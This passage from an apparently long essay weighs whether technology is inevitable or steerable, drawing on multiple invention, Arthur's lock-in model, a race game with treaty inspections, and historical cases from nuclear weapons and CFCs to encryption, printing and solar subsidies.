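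Multiple invention is much more common among famous inventions. The essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105, more than one person had described a workable version or seriously tried to build it. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one person succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. The counts depend on judgement, because it is often unclear who had heard of whose work. Thomas Hancock, for instance, patented vulcanized rubber in England after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

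These are high rates, but they don't show inevitability either. When μ is about 0.9 in Price's orchard, 38 per cent of the picked apples have more than one hand on them, and 41 per cent of all the apples remain on the tree. On the looser count of 105, the untouched share is still 24 per cent. Real inventors aren't blindfolded, so these percentages are only illustrations. The true share of missed inventions could be lower, because news of a success stops rivals who would have made the same invention. It could also be higher, because unpromising ideas attract few people and so produce few multiples.

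Clancy concludes that the main trunk of knowledge is robust but its branches and twigs are not. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, is closer to Mechanize and says inventors working independently produced almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time. But he adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a failed experiment. For example, nobody was competing with the chemist Roy Plunkett to discover Teflon in 1938, when he cut open a gas cylinder that seemed empty and found a slippery white powder inside.

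The number of multiples also depends on what counts as the same invention. The business-school magazine INSEAD Knowledge notes that some pairs of scientific papers are more alike than others. Hall and Héroult used the same process. Edison and several earlier inventors all made electric lamps, but most of the earlier ones burned out too fast to sell. Nearly every invention is a multiple if it is described broadly enough, for example as "a lamp that runs on electricity", but this shows only that broad descriptions of technology are hard to get wrong.

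### Two continents and a missing wheel

When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, his ancestors and the Aztecs' had been separated for more than ten thousand years. Yet Barnett and colleagues note that both societies had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids around public squares, cotton cloth, money, the concept of zero, and kings with tax officials and professional armies. Unlike the telephone story, these similarities can't be explained by copying.

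This sample is smaller than it looks, however, because Spain had invented few of these things. Its zero came from India by way of the Arabs, and its gunpowder came from China. The comparison is therefore between two landmasses, within each of which people borrowed from one another. Farming is a stronger example, since people began it independently in at least half a dozen parts of the world. Timing varied much more. Mesopotamians were writing by about 3200 BC, more than two thousand years before the peoples of Mexico. Tasmanians, long cut off by the sea, had neither farming nor writing when Europeans arrived.

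Drago's best counterexample is the wheel. People in ancient Mexico made small wheeled figures, perhaps toys, but the Aztecs did not use wheels for transport. The Maya built a straight causeway more than sixty miles long but travelled it on foot. The usual explanation is that they had no oxen or horses. Drago replies that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs instead of using carts. He is right about the wheelbarrow but less clearly right about the llamas, since many Inca roads used steps to climb mountains.

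Barnett and colleagues can answer this objection because they claim only that societies converge when they face similar problems with similar resources. A cart, for example, is less useful to a society without oxen. Drago thinks this makes their position unfalsifiable. If every technology that appears must have been worth having, and every one that doesn't must have lacked a decisive advantage, no historical evidence could count against it. He also mentions skills that people lost, such as the Roman recipe for concrete.

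One way to test the claim is to estimate when each invention first became possible and see how long people then took to invent it. The blog (Roughly) Daily reproduces an attempt by the writer Brian Potter, who asked the AI model Claude to make such estimates for 166 major inventions. About two-thirds appeared within fifty years of the earliest plausible date. Thirty took more than a century by the average estimate, and eight took more than a thousand years. The delays got much shorter after 1900.

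This supports Mechanize for recent times, but only moderately. The dates are guesses by an AI that knew what actually happened. The list also includes only things that people did invent, so it omits anything they could have built in 1900 but still haven't thought of. And a fifty-year delay is longer than most working lives, though it may be short in the history of technology.

### Do differences pile up or fade?

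A single decision can sometimes affect every branch at once. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, nuclear war might have followed. If history contains many moments like this, two histories that start out almost the same could end up with few technologies in common. Laws, markets and customs add further differences. For example, the Chinese script made movable type less useful in China than in Europe.

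Barnett and colleagues could reply that differences accumulate only where nothing corrects them. If one inventor gives up, another with the same tools and customers can invent the same thing. Even a terrible war might only delay technological development, provided enough people survived to rebuild. Whether differences grow or fade is partly an empirical question, and political divisions have twice separated groups of scientists, creating something like an experiment.

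The First World War delayed journals and ended most shared conferences. Clancy reports research by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, who found that scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent compared with before the war. The titles of papers from the two sides also became less alike with each year of the war. The Cold War separated Soviet and Western scientists for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years on a problem that stumped every colleague he asked, then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Doctors in Soviet Georgia kept treating infections with viruses that kill bacteria, a method that most Western doctors had abandoned for antibiotics.

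Yet both blocs built jet aircraft, nuclear weapons, satellites and digital computers. Copying explains some of this, including part of the Soviet bomb programme, which had spies at Los Alamos, but it does not explain Sputnik, which was the first satellite. So the blocs' technologies differed in detail for decades but stayed broadly similar, much as Clancy's comparison with trunk and twigs would suggest.

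Barnett and colleagues rely on economic incentives they call "unavoidable", but these depend partly on patents, taxes, subsidies and public purchases, and societies can become better at coordinating such policies. No institution in 1800 could have run a worldwide vaccination campaign, but by 1977 the World Health Organization had led one that ended the spread of smallpox. Evidence from centuries when states hardly cooperated may therefore be a poor guide to what they could do later.

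Mechanize could best reply that nobody stood to gain much from keeping smallpox. When a technology makes its owner rich or powerful, cooperation to prevent it has to include every serious competitor and has to last, because one holdout can build it and force the others to follow. Even a society that had become better at cooperating would face that problem. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay or regulate such technologies but doubt that governments can do without them permanently. Their answer depends on how well bans and treaties have worked, which the frequency of multiple discovery does not show.

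### How chance can choose between technologies

The stream metaphor works only if there is one valley. Rain that falls on a ridge may run down either side, and a gust of wind can determine which. The economist Brian Arthur modeled this kind of process in his 1989 paper "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events". The paper is the standard account of *path dependence*, the lasting effect of early and sometimes accidental events on which of several possible outcomes prevails.

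Suppose that two technologies, A and B, do the same job. Half of all buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive one at a time in random order. Each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because makers learn to build it better and repair shops stock its parts. Let *n*A and *n*B be the numbers of earlier buyers. With some simple numbers, the value to each kind of buyer is:

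| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + 0.5 × *n*A | 8 + 0.5 × *n*B |
| Buyer who prefers B | 8 + 0.5 × *n*A | 10 + 0.5 × *n*B |

At first everyone buys what they prefer, so the lead moves back and forth at random. But a buyer who prefers B will choose A once 8 + 0.5*n_A is greater than 10 + 0.5*n_B, which happens when A is more than four buyers ahead. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead only grows. The same can happen for B. With these numbers, one technology takes over after 25 buyers on average, and each has an even chance of winning. Without the bonus for earlier adoptions, the two would keep sharing the market about equally.

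An observer who knew every number in the table could predict with confidence that one technology would take over. He could not say which.

The winning technology may also be the worse one. In another of Arthur's examples, all buyers have the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and would be worth 20 after a hundred adoptions, while technology B starts at 4 but would rise to 34 after the same number. Each buyer chooses A because it is better at the time, so B never gets the adoptions it needs to overtake A.

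Undoing the result gets steadily more expensive as A's lead grows. When A leads by five in the first example, a subsidy of just over 0.5 will persuade a buyer who prefers B to choose it. When A leads by a hundred, the subsidy has to exceed 48. Collingridge described the same rise in the cost of control, and here it occurs even if everybody knows exactly what is wrong with A.

Arthur's model leaves out some ways to avoid lock-in. Its buyers don't look ahead, and nobody owns either technology, whereas a firm that owned B could sell the first few thousand at a loss. If the bonus levels off, both technologies may survive. A big enough difference in quality can also overcome a head start. If every buyer valued B at 20 more than A, A would need a lead of over 40 to keep them. Drago hopes early sales will let AI that assists workers improve faster than AI that replaces them, but Barnett and colleagues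 expect the advantage of replacing workers to be too large for any head start to overcome.

Nuclear power is a well-documented case of lock-in. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary "light" water to cool the core and slow the neutrons. The economist Robin Cowan traced this in 1990 to the US Navy, which in the early 1950s wanted a reactor compact enough for a submarine. When the American government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the navy's programme, and the plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. General Electric and Westinghouse sold the next light-water stations at fixed prices that lost them money, and experience with each one made the design a safer choice for the next customer. France began with gas-cooled reactors but switched to light water around 1969.

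Cowan thought a rival to the light-water reactor might have turned out better, but nobody can be sure, because the rivals were never developed as much. Britain stayed with gas cooling and had long delays and high costs, while Canada's heavy-water reactors have run well enough that other countries bought them. Even if light water was best, power companies did not choose it by comparing mature versions of each design.

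The QWERTY keyboard is a more famous example, but a more doubtful one. Paul David, the economist who studied electric motors in factories, argued in 1985 that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew them. In his account, the world therefore kept a layout from the 1870s even though August Dvorak had patented a faster one in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the main evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from wartime navy tests in which Dvorak himself had probably taken part. A government study in 1956 found no advantage that would justify retraining typists.

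Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger argument about typing speed, so QWERTY is poor evidence that markets get stuck with bad technology. It is still evidence that designs get adopted by chance. If several layouts work about equally well, efficiency can't explain why English typists use QWERTY while French typists still use AZERTY.

### Written but unreadable

The future of technology could be "already written" even though forecasters predict it badly, because something can be settled and still unknown. Popper's point that nobody can have tomorrow's knowledge today holds whether or not that knowledge is inevitable. The claim that technology is inevitable and the claim that it is hard to predict also often concern different things. Mechanize's evidence is about the broad kinds of technology that people end up with, while forecasters mostly go wrong about when a technology will arrive and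 what it will do.

By the 1870s several people were trying to send speech along a wire, and somebody would very probably have invented the telephone before 1900. Exactly when was less certain, and how people would use it was less certain still. From 1893 a company in Budapest read the news and played music to its subscribers by telephone all day, decades before radio stations did the same. Nothing about the device would have stopped people from thinking of it mainly as a way to broadcast.

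Differences like these can matter more than the shared outcome. *Water Above the Ocean* compares them to the end of the British Empire. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all likely to become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and mostly peacefully, but India's independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

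Barnett and colleagues claim both that the outline of technology is fixed and that it includes machines that do virtually all human work. The history of aluminium and jet engines shows that people tend to find what is possible and profitable, but it doesn't show whether full automation is both. That question needs evidence about AI and the economy.

The history of AI fits the view that the main technologies would be invented whatever people chose. Several researchers independently worked out backpropagation, the usual method of training neural networks, between the 1960s and the 1980s, so the loss of any one of them would probably have made little difference. Barnett and colleagues add that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. On their account, human choices can have delayed it very little.

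Drago, by contrast, thinks people's choices in the same years brought general AI decades closer. Google chose to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have earned it more, and OpenAI began with donors who expected no return. His evidence is that experts now expect general AI much sooner than they did in 2020, but they may simply have been wrong in 2020. Still, much of the computing power that Barnett and colleagues treat as setting a natural starting date came from graphics chips, which improved for years because people wanted better video games. Without that market, the same discovery might have come later.

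No one knows how long it would have been delayed. A ten-year delay would hardly show in a comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, but it is more than twice as long as the public has had ChatGPT. Even Barnett and colleagues treat the date as open, since they say the only real choice is whether to speed up automation or leave others to begin it.

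## Can people stop, delay or redirect a technology?

Delaying a technology by ten years is a way of steering it. People have also stopped some technologies and redirected others, but they have rarely kept a useful one out of every country permanently. The main obstacle is competition, because whoever holds back may lose to someone who doesn't.

### How competition spreads technology

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, described the mechanism, which he calls "military–economic adaptationism". Societies adopt or reject technologies for many reasons, including taste, religion and politics. But some technologies make a society richer or better armed, and the societies that adopt them take land, trade and capital from the rest, or frighten them into copying. Over time these technologies spread, whether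 or not most people wanted them. This mechanism explains how technology can seem to drive history without having a will or logic of its own, and it doesn't depend on Land's runaway growth.

Discussing the stirrup, Lynn White remarked that technology merely opens a door. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that military and economic competition "forces us through".

His clearest example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early seventeenth century, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns. For about two hundred years this did Japan little harm, because it was an island at peace and foreign powers mostly left it alone. Then in 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States Navy arrived with steamships and cannon, demanded that Japan open itself to trade, and promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years later the shogunate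 fell, and the new government set out to learn Western industry as fast as it could.

Dafoe overstates how far Japan had given up guns. The shoguns restricted them, but lords kept stores of matchlocks, and farmers used them to scare animals off their crops. Japan had, however, missed two centuries of improvements to guns and ships elsewhere. The episode still fits his mechanism, but it shows how slowly the mechanism can work, since several generations of Japanese lived under the choice to restrict guns before competition ended it.

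The mechanism works only if the technology gives a large advantage over people who lack it, and a rival is close enough, and hostile or greedy enough, to use that advantage. No ally or higher authority can be protecting those who hold back. Somebody must also adopt the technology first, since a weapon that nobody has built puts no pressure on anyone. Dafoe adds that historians who study a single workshop or ministry mostly see people making choices, while those who study whole centuries see the choices that survived. He also grants that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, though the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments.

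### The race as a game

A simple game shows why two rivals may race even if both would prefer not to. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a dangerous weapon. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each country, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

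Now suppose the two countries sign a treaty, and inspectors catch a lone racer with probability *p*. The penalty lowers the racer's payoff by 5, so racing alone is worth 4 − 5*p* on average. If *p* is at least 0.2, this is no more than 3, which is what each country gets when both keep the treaty. Neither country then gains by breaking the treaty alone, so catching one cheat in five can be enough.

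But inspection doesn't remove the danger of a race. If A expects B to race, A still does better by racing too, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth *q*(4 − 5*p*) + (1 − *q*). Restraint is better when *p* × *q* is greater than 0.2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, A does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 40 per cent. If they catch a quarter, that chance must be above 80 per cent.

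Whether the treaty holds also depends on the payoff from racing alone. If a substitute works almost as well as the weapon, that payoff might be only 3.1, and a 2 per cent chance of detection would be enough to keep the treaty stable. If the payoff is more than 8, a penalty of 5 cannot deter racing even if inspectors catch every cheat.

Real cases usually have more than two players. If ten countries each have an independent 95 per cent chance of showing restraint, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 per cent. The numbers in the table also depend on both sides thinking that a race would leave them worse off. Countries that think the technology is harmless have no reason to want a treaty.

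### Nuclear and biological weapons

Barnett and colleagues similarly think people can forgo a technology only if it has good substitutes or its benefits come slowly. For example, coal, oil and gas can replace nuclear power, and human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. They expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although governments may be able to delay or regulate it.

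Drago objects that this is much narrower than their opening claim about technology in general. To answer his complaint that their position is unfalsifiable, a test has to be based on what people at the time thought a technology was worth, whether or not anyone built it.

Barnett and colleagues call weapons like the atomic bomb the "true test" of human control, and the bomb has spread less widely than many people expected in the early 1960s. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He added that as many as 25 countries might have the weapons in the 1970s (quoted in Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). There were about six in 1970 and seven in 1975, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has them, and India, which tested a device in 1974.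 There are nine today.

Gard's shortened quotation leaves out the condition in Kennedy's forecast. The version in Time's *Week of Mar. 29, 1963* includes the words "unless we are successful", and Kennedy was worried at the time about slow talks on a nuclear test ban. In a speech that June, reprinted in part by the Carnegie Endowment (2003), he argued that such a ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of the weapons. The low count could therefore mean that the effort worked, but it could also mean that he exaggerated the danger or that fewer countries wanted the bomb than he thought.

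Many countries wanted nuclear weapons, at least for a while. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that countries undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and Brazil all gave up theirs, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Some of these countries had an American promise of protection, or feared losing one. Nearly every country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which brought inspections. Bomb fuel is also hard to make, and the plants it requires are large and difficult to hide.

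In 1965, advisers to President Johnson judged in the US State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* that a major effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubted that other countries would go without these weapons indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union kept up their arms race. The arms race continued, and the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them in the 1980s, but most other countries still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

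So governments failed to stop nuclear weapons but delayed and limited their spread. One could defend Mechanize's rule by counting an ally's protection as a substitute for having one's own bomb, which is reasonable for Japan or West Germany. But governments choose to form defence alliances. If an ally's protection counts as a substitute, then people can sometimes make a technology easier to do without, and the rule no longer describes a fixed limit on their control.

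The treaty banning biological weapons did not provide for inspectors, and it failed to stop the Soviet programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and cheap germ weapons would mostly have helped weaker countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government did not admit the leak until 1992.

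In the game's terms, *p* was close to zero. The treaty stopped open programmes but did not control the Soviet one. If germ weapons had given a decisive advantage, the countries that complied would have lost out to the one that cheated, but they did not. The Soviet Union never found a purpose for its stockpile that its nuclear weapons didn't already serve.

### Cloning, vaccines and the ozone layer

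Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and scientists in Shanghai announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Dozens of countries ban human cloning, and doctors who tried it would risk their careers. So people have stopped human cloning so far, but this is weak evidence that they can control technology, because few people want to clone humans and most attempts at cloning animals fail. Barnett and colleagues also point out that human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation.

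Gene editing is a slightly less clear example of people stopping a technology. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The rules had failed to prevent the births, but no clinic is known to have turned his method into a business.

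AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked for technologies that people chose not to pursue despite strong incentives. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. The group also lists plausible cases that it has not examined, including human genetic engineering, CFCs and various weapons.

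Challenge trials seem to contradict Mechanize's rule, since their benefits can be quick and large. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have made Covid vaccines available over a month earlier. That could have prevented many thousands of deaths and avoided economic losses of billions of dollars, or even trillions. But no one ran a challenge trial of a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines based on ordinary trials. Ethics committees take the blame if a volunteer dies and get little credit if a vaccine arrives early, so they have a strong reason to refuse.

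The rule still holds in this case because it concerns advantages to whoever adopts the technology, and most of the benefit of earlier vaccines would have gone to the public. It isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines a month or two sooner. The group says that uncertainty over who could have captured the benefits is the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

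Geoengineering is harder for Mechanize to explain. Planes could spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, and the benefit to a single large country at tens of billions a year or more by mid-century. If those estimates are right and nothing goes badly wrong, one country could pay for the whole scheme and still come out ahead, but none has done so. The benefits are still decades away, which fits the rule and may be enough to explain why. But that doesn't explain why there has been so little research. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has held it back.

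Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when scientists discovered in the 1970s that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later joined. Production has since fallen by about 99 per cent. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch. Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air, and in 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned type had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

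Mechanize's rule predicts that people could give up CFCs, because CFCs had substitutes. But when the treaty was signed, good substitutes for many uses were not yet on the market. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely, and stepped it up again as a treaty approached. Governments thus redirected the industry towards chemicals it had been slow to develop.

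### Encryption and printing

Strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can decode them, is a better example for Mechanize. The American government classed it as a munition and restricted its export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for three years but never charged him, although Barnett and colleagues write that it was "prosecuting developers". In 1993 the government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it.

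US export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad for some years, but then failed. Under the controls, American companies sold foreign customers weaker versions of their software. In 1997 a graduate student broke a message encrypted at the permitted strength in three and a half hours, and by January 2000 the government had given up most of the controls. They failed because people could copy programs for free without officials seeing it, and because companies wanted secure online shopping.

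European rulers had a similar problem with printed books, and none of them stopped the press for long. In January 1535 Francis I of France banned all printing after Protestants put up posters attacking the Catholic Mass, but he backed down within weeks. Other rulers allowed printing but required printers to get their work licensed. Printers could still move to a more tolerant city, and smugglers could carry their books back across the border.

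Barnett and colleagues conclude that Catholic monarchies failed to hold back Protestantism. That is true of Europe as a whole, but Protestantism never gained much of a following in Spain, where the crown licensed books and the Inquisition pursued people who read banned ones. England's licensing system lasted, with interruptions, until 1695. Governments that could not stop printing could still control part of its use for a century or more.

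### What Mechanize's rule leaves out

The table compares the six technologies. The judgements in the last two columns are rough.

| Technology | Outcome | Gain from having it when rivals don't | Can outsiders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Not stopped; spread delayed and limited | Very large | Often |
| Biological weapons | Open programmes stopped; Soviet programme not controlled | Doubtful | Rarely |
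| Human cloning | Stopped so far | Small | Probably, after a birth |
| CFCs | Redirected to substitutes | Moderate | Yes |
| Strong encryption | Delayed abroad, then not controlled | Large | Rarely |
| Printing | Not stopped; use controlled in some countries | Large | Presses yes, smuggled books rarely |

Mechanize is right that nobody prevented any of the three technologies with the largest gains. But encryption and printing spread almost everywhere, while after eighty years only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The bomb's gains were at least as large, so their size can't explain the difference, but the difficulty of making and hiding bomb fuel can. This suggests that how easy a technology is to copy, and how easy the copying is to detect, matter at least as much as whether it has a substitute.

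Six cases can't establish this, especially since Barnett and colleagues themselves chose four of them. But they do show that "people cannot forgo a technology entirely" and "people cannot control it" are different claims. People have not forgone the nuclear bomb entirely, but limiting it to nine countries has probably made a very large difference to the world.

### Changing what inventors work on

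Governments can also influence technology without forbidding anything, by changing which inventions are profitable. The economist Philippe Aghion and four colleagues measured this in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), using car engine patents from several thousand companies and individual inventors. They classified patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for ordinary combustion engines as "dirty".

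Fuel prices differ between countries, largely because of taxes, and each car maker sells in a different mix of countries. A company that sells mostly where petrol is expensive has more reason to develop cars that don't need it. The economists used these differences to separate the effect of fuel prices from worldwide trends. They found that a 10 per cent higher fuel price went with about 10 per cent more clean patents and roughly 6 per cent fewer dirty ones.

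They also found path dependence, in that companies with a long record of dirty patents tended to produce more of them, as did inventors who worked near others in the same field. In their simulation, fuel prices had to rise by about 40 per cent for the world's stock of clean car patents to overtake the dirty stock within fifteen years. Patents are an imperfect measure because they don't show how many cars, if any, use an invention. Still, this is good evidence that taxes affect which technologies people invent, even when governments set them only to raise revenue.

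The cost per watt of solar panels has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the mid-1970s, partly because of government policy. Early panels were too expensive for almost anything except satellites, but Japan subsidized rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. These governments applied Wright's law by paying for the early, expensive units. Chinese manufacturers then built enormous factories to meet the demand. In a 2018 study, Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik attributed about 60 per cent of the fall between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market.

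Drago's main example of successful steering is renewable energy, though he is wrong that it supplies close to half of all electricity. Renewables make up about half of the world's generating capacity but produce only about a third of its electricity, because the sun and wind are not always available. World coal use also reached a record in 2024, which shows that making a clean technology cheap does not by itself remove the dirty one.

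Dafoe is more sceptical of such stories and thinks people often exaggerate path dependence, because some technologies were more practical than their rivals. Solar panels might well have become cheap eventually without Germany's subsidies, as better methods of working with silicon spread from the electronics industry. But carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, so getting cheap panels twenty years sooner matters a great deal, even if they would have come anyway.

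### Putting protection first

*Differential technology development* means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. Jonas Sandbrink, Dafoe and three colleagues developed it in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. The first makes a dangerous technology safer, as a seatbelt does for a car. The second defends people against outside harm, as a vaccine does. The third replaces the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal.

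Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned the idea into a variety of accelerationism. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* he called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He agrees with effective accelerationists that technology has mostly been good for people and that people lose a lot when it is stopped. But he thinks the direction of progress matters too, and wants more work on things like air filters, vaccines and secure software. His view therefore requires that people can steer technology to some extent, which unconditional accelerationists deny.

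This approach has an advantage over treaties, because one country or company can begin without anyone else's consent. It can also change the incentive to race. In the game, a country that restrains while its rival races gets 0. If a good defence raises that to 2, restraint becomes the better reply to a racing rival, because racing still gives only 1. Mutual racing is then no longer an equilibrium. If inspectors also catch more than one lone racer in five, restraint is better whatever the rival does. However, many weapons have no good defence.

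Covid vaccines are a partial success for the approach. After earlier outbreaks of related viruses, American government scientists worked out how to stabilize the spike protein that coronaviruses use to enter cells. When Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus in January 2020, researchers designed a vaccine within days. Scientists could prepare without predicting that particular virus because they knew that coronaviruses were dangerous and had much in common.

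Few cases are that favourable. Dafoe points out that someone who wants to change the order of inventions has to find two workable paths and then predict which will have better consequences. Businesses already pay well for people who can find workable paths. Predicting the consequences is hard because people have weak foresight, which is also what produces Collingridge's dilemma.

AI safety research may also make little difference if companies would have funded it anyway. Dafoe's example is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Researchers worried about AI safety helped to develop it, and it became essential to commercial chatbots. He suggests that companies might have developed it a couple of years later without them. He still supports such research, but thinks safety researchers should look for problems that companies would not solve in time.

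Inventing a protection doesn't always get it used, either. Inventors had patented seatbelts by the 1880s, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but Britain didn't require people in front seats to wear one until 1983. Drivers and legislators caused much of the delay.

### When steering works, and how often

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that it is much easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop it spreading once it exists, because by then people have the designs and skills and can see the benefits. Nuclear weapons are an exception because their designs spread more easily than their fuel. Controls work better when a technology depends on something scarce and visible, such as that fuel.

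Scientists have unusual influence at this early stage because there are few of them and they depend on one another for funding and reputation. Research on geoengineering, for example, was close to taboo for decades. One prominent figure broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

Disapproval works best when it backs up enforceable rules. A company that broke safety law to build a nuclear power station would lose both its licence and its reputation. Limiting a technology's use can also slow its development. Nuclear plants had been getting cheaper as companies built more of them, but around 1970 public opposition and new regulations began to raise costs. Companies then built fewer plants, so they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

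Maas adds that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful or profitable. Projects controlled by a single institution were also easier to abandon, because one decision could end them.

None of this shows how often attempts to steer a technology succeed. In a comment on the forum GreaterWrong, Maas says he has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, but that many need much more investigation. The candidates include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, also planned a weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, but the United States never built it.

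Maas thinks the historical record understates how often people have held back a technology. The weapons that armies used are well known, but plans that officials cancelled end up in footnotes or secret archives. Historians may also assume that a technology was cancelled because it could never have worked, when the people who cancelled it were worried about its risks.

It is at least as easy to make the opposite error and count technologies that failed for ordinary reasons as cases of restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but heavy batteries and short range are a simpler explanation. Teller's giant bomb would have had little military use. Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases the people in charge stopped because they thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant. Concern about risks, treaties or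 public opinion seems to have been decisive in only a few.

Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. In 1985, a researcher listing cases of restraint could have wrongly included the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which continued in secret after the 1972 treaty banned such weapons.

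## Does it follow that technology should be sped up?

Accelerationism's two claims don't settle whether people should use whatever control they have over technology to speed it up or slow it down. Both claims describe how the world is, and they support a recommendation only when combined with a premise about what is good. The philosopher David Hume complained in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step.

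People who accept something like both claims have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that technique had spread into all of life and escaped human direction, and he thought this was a disaster for freedom. Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, read Ellul closely. In his 1995 manifesto, he called for the destruction of industrial society, partly because he thought nobody could reform it. Land sees modernity similarly but wants more of it. They disagree mainly about whether the result is worth having, so accelerationists need to argue separately that it is.

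### Letting go, or working less

Unconditional accelerationists try to avoid saying that technology should be sped up. Vincent Garton, one of the first to write about the position, answers "What is to be done?" with "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go". Xenogothic prefers a phrase from Deleuze, "make yourself worthy of the process". This advice is consistent with thinking that no collective programme can work. But it assumes that the process deserves the effort, and people's inability to stop the process doesn't show that it does.

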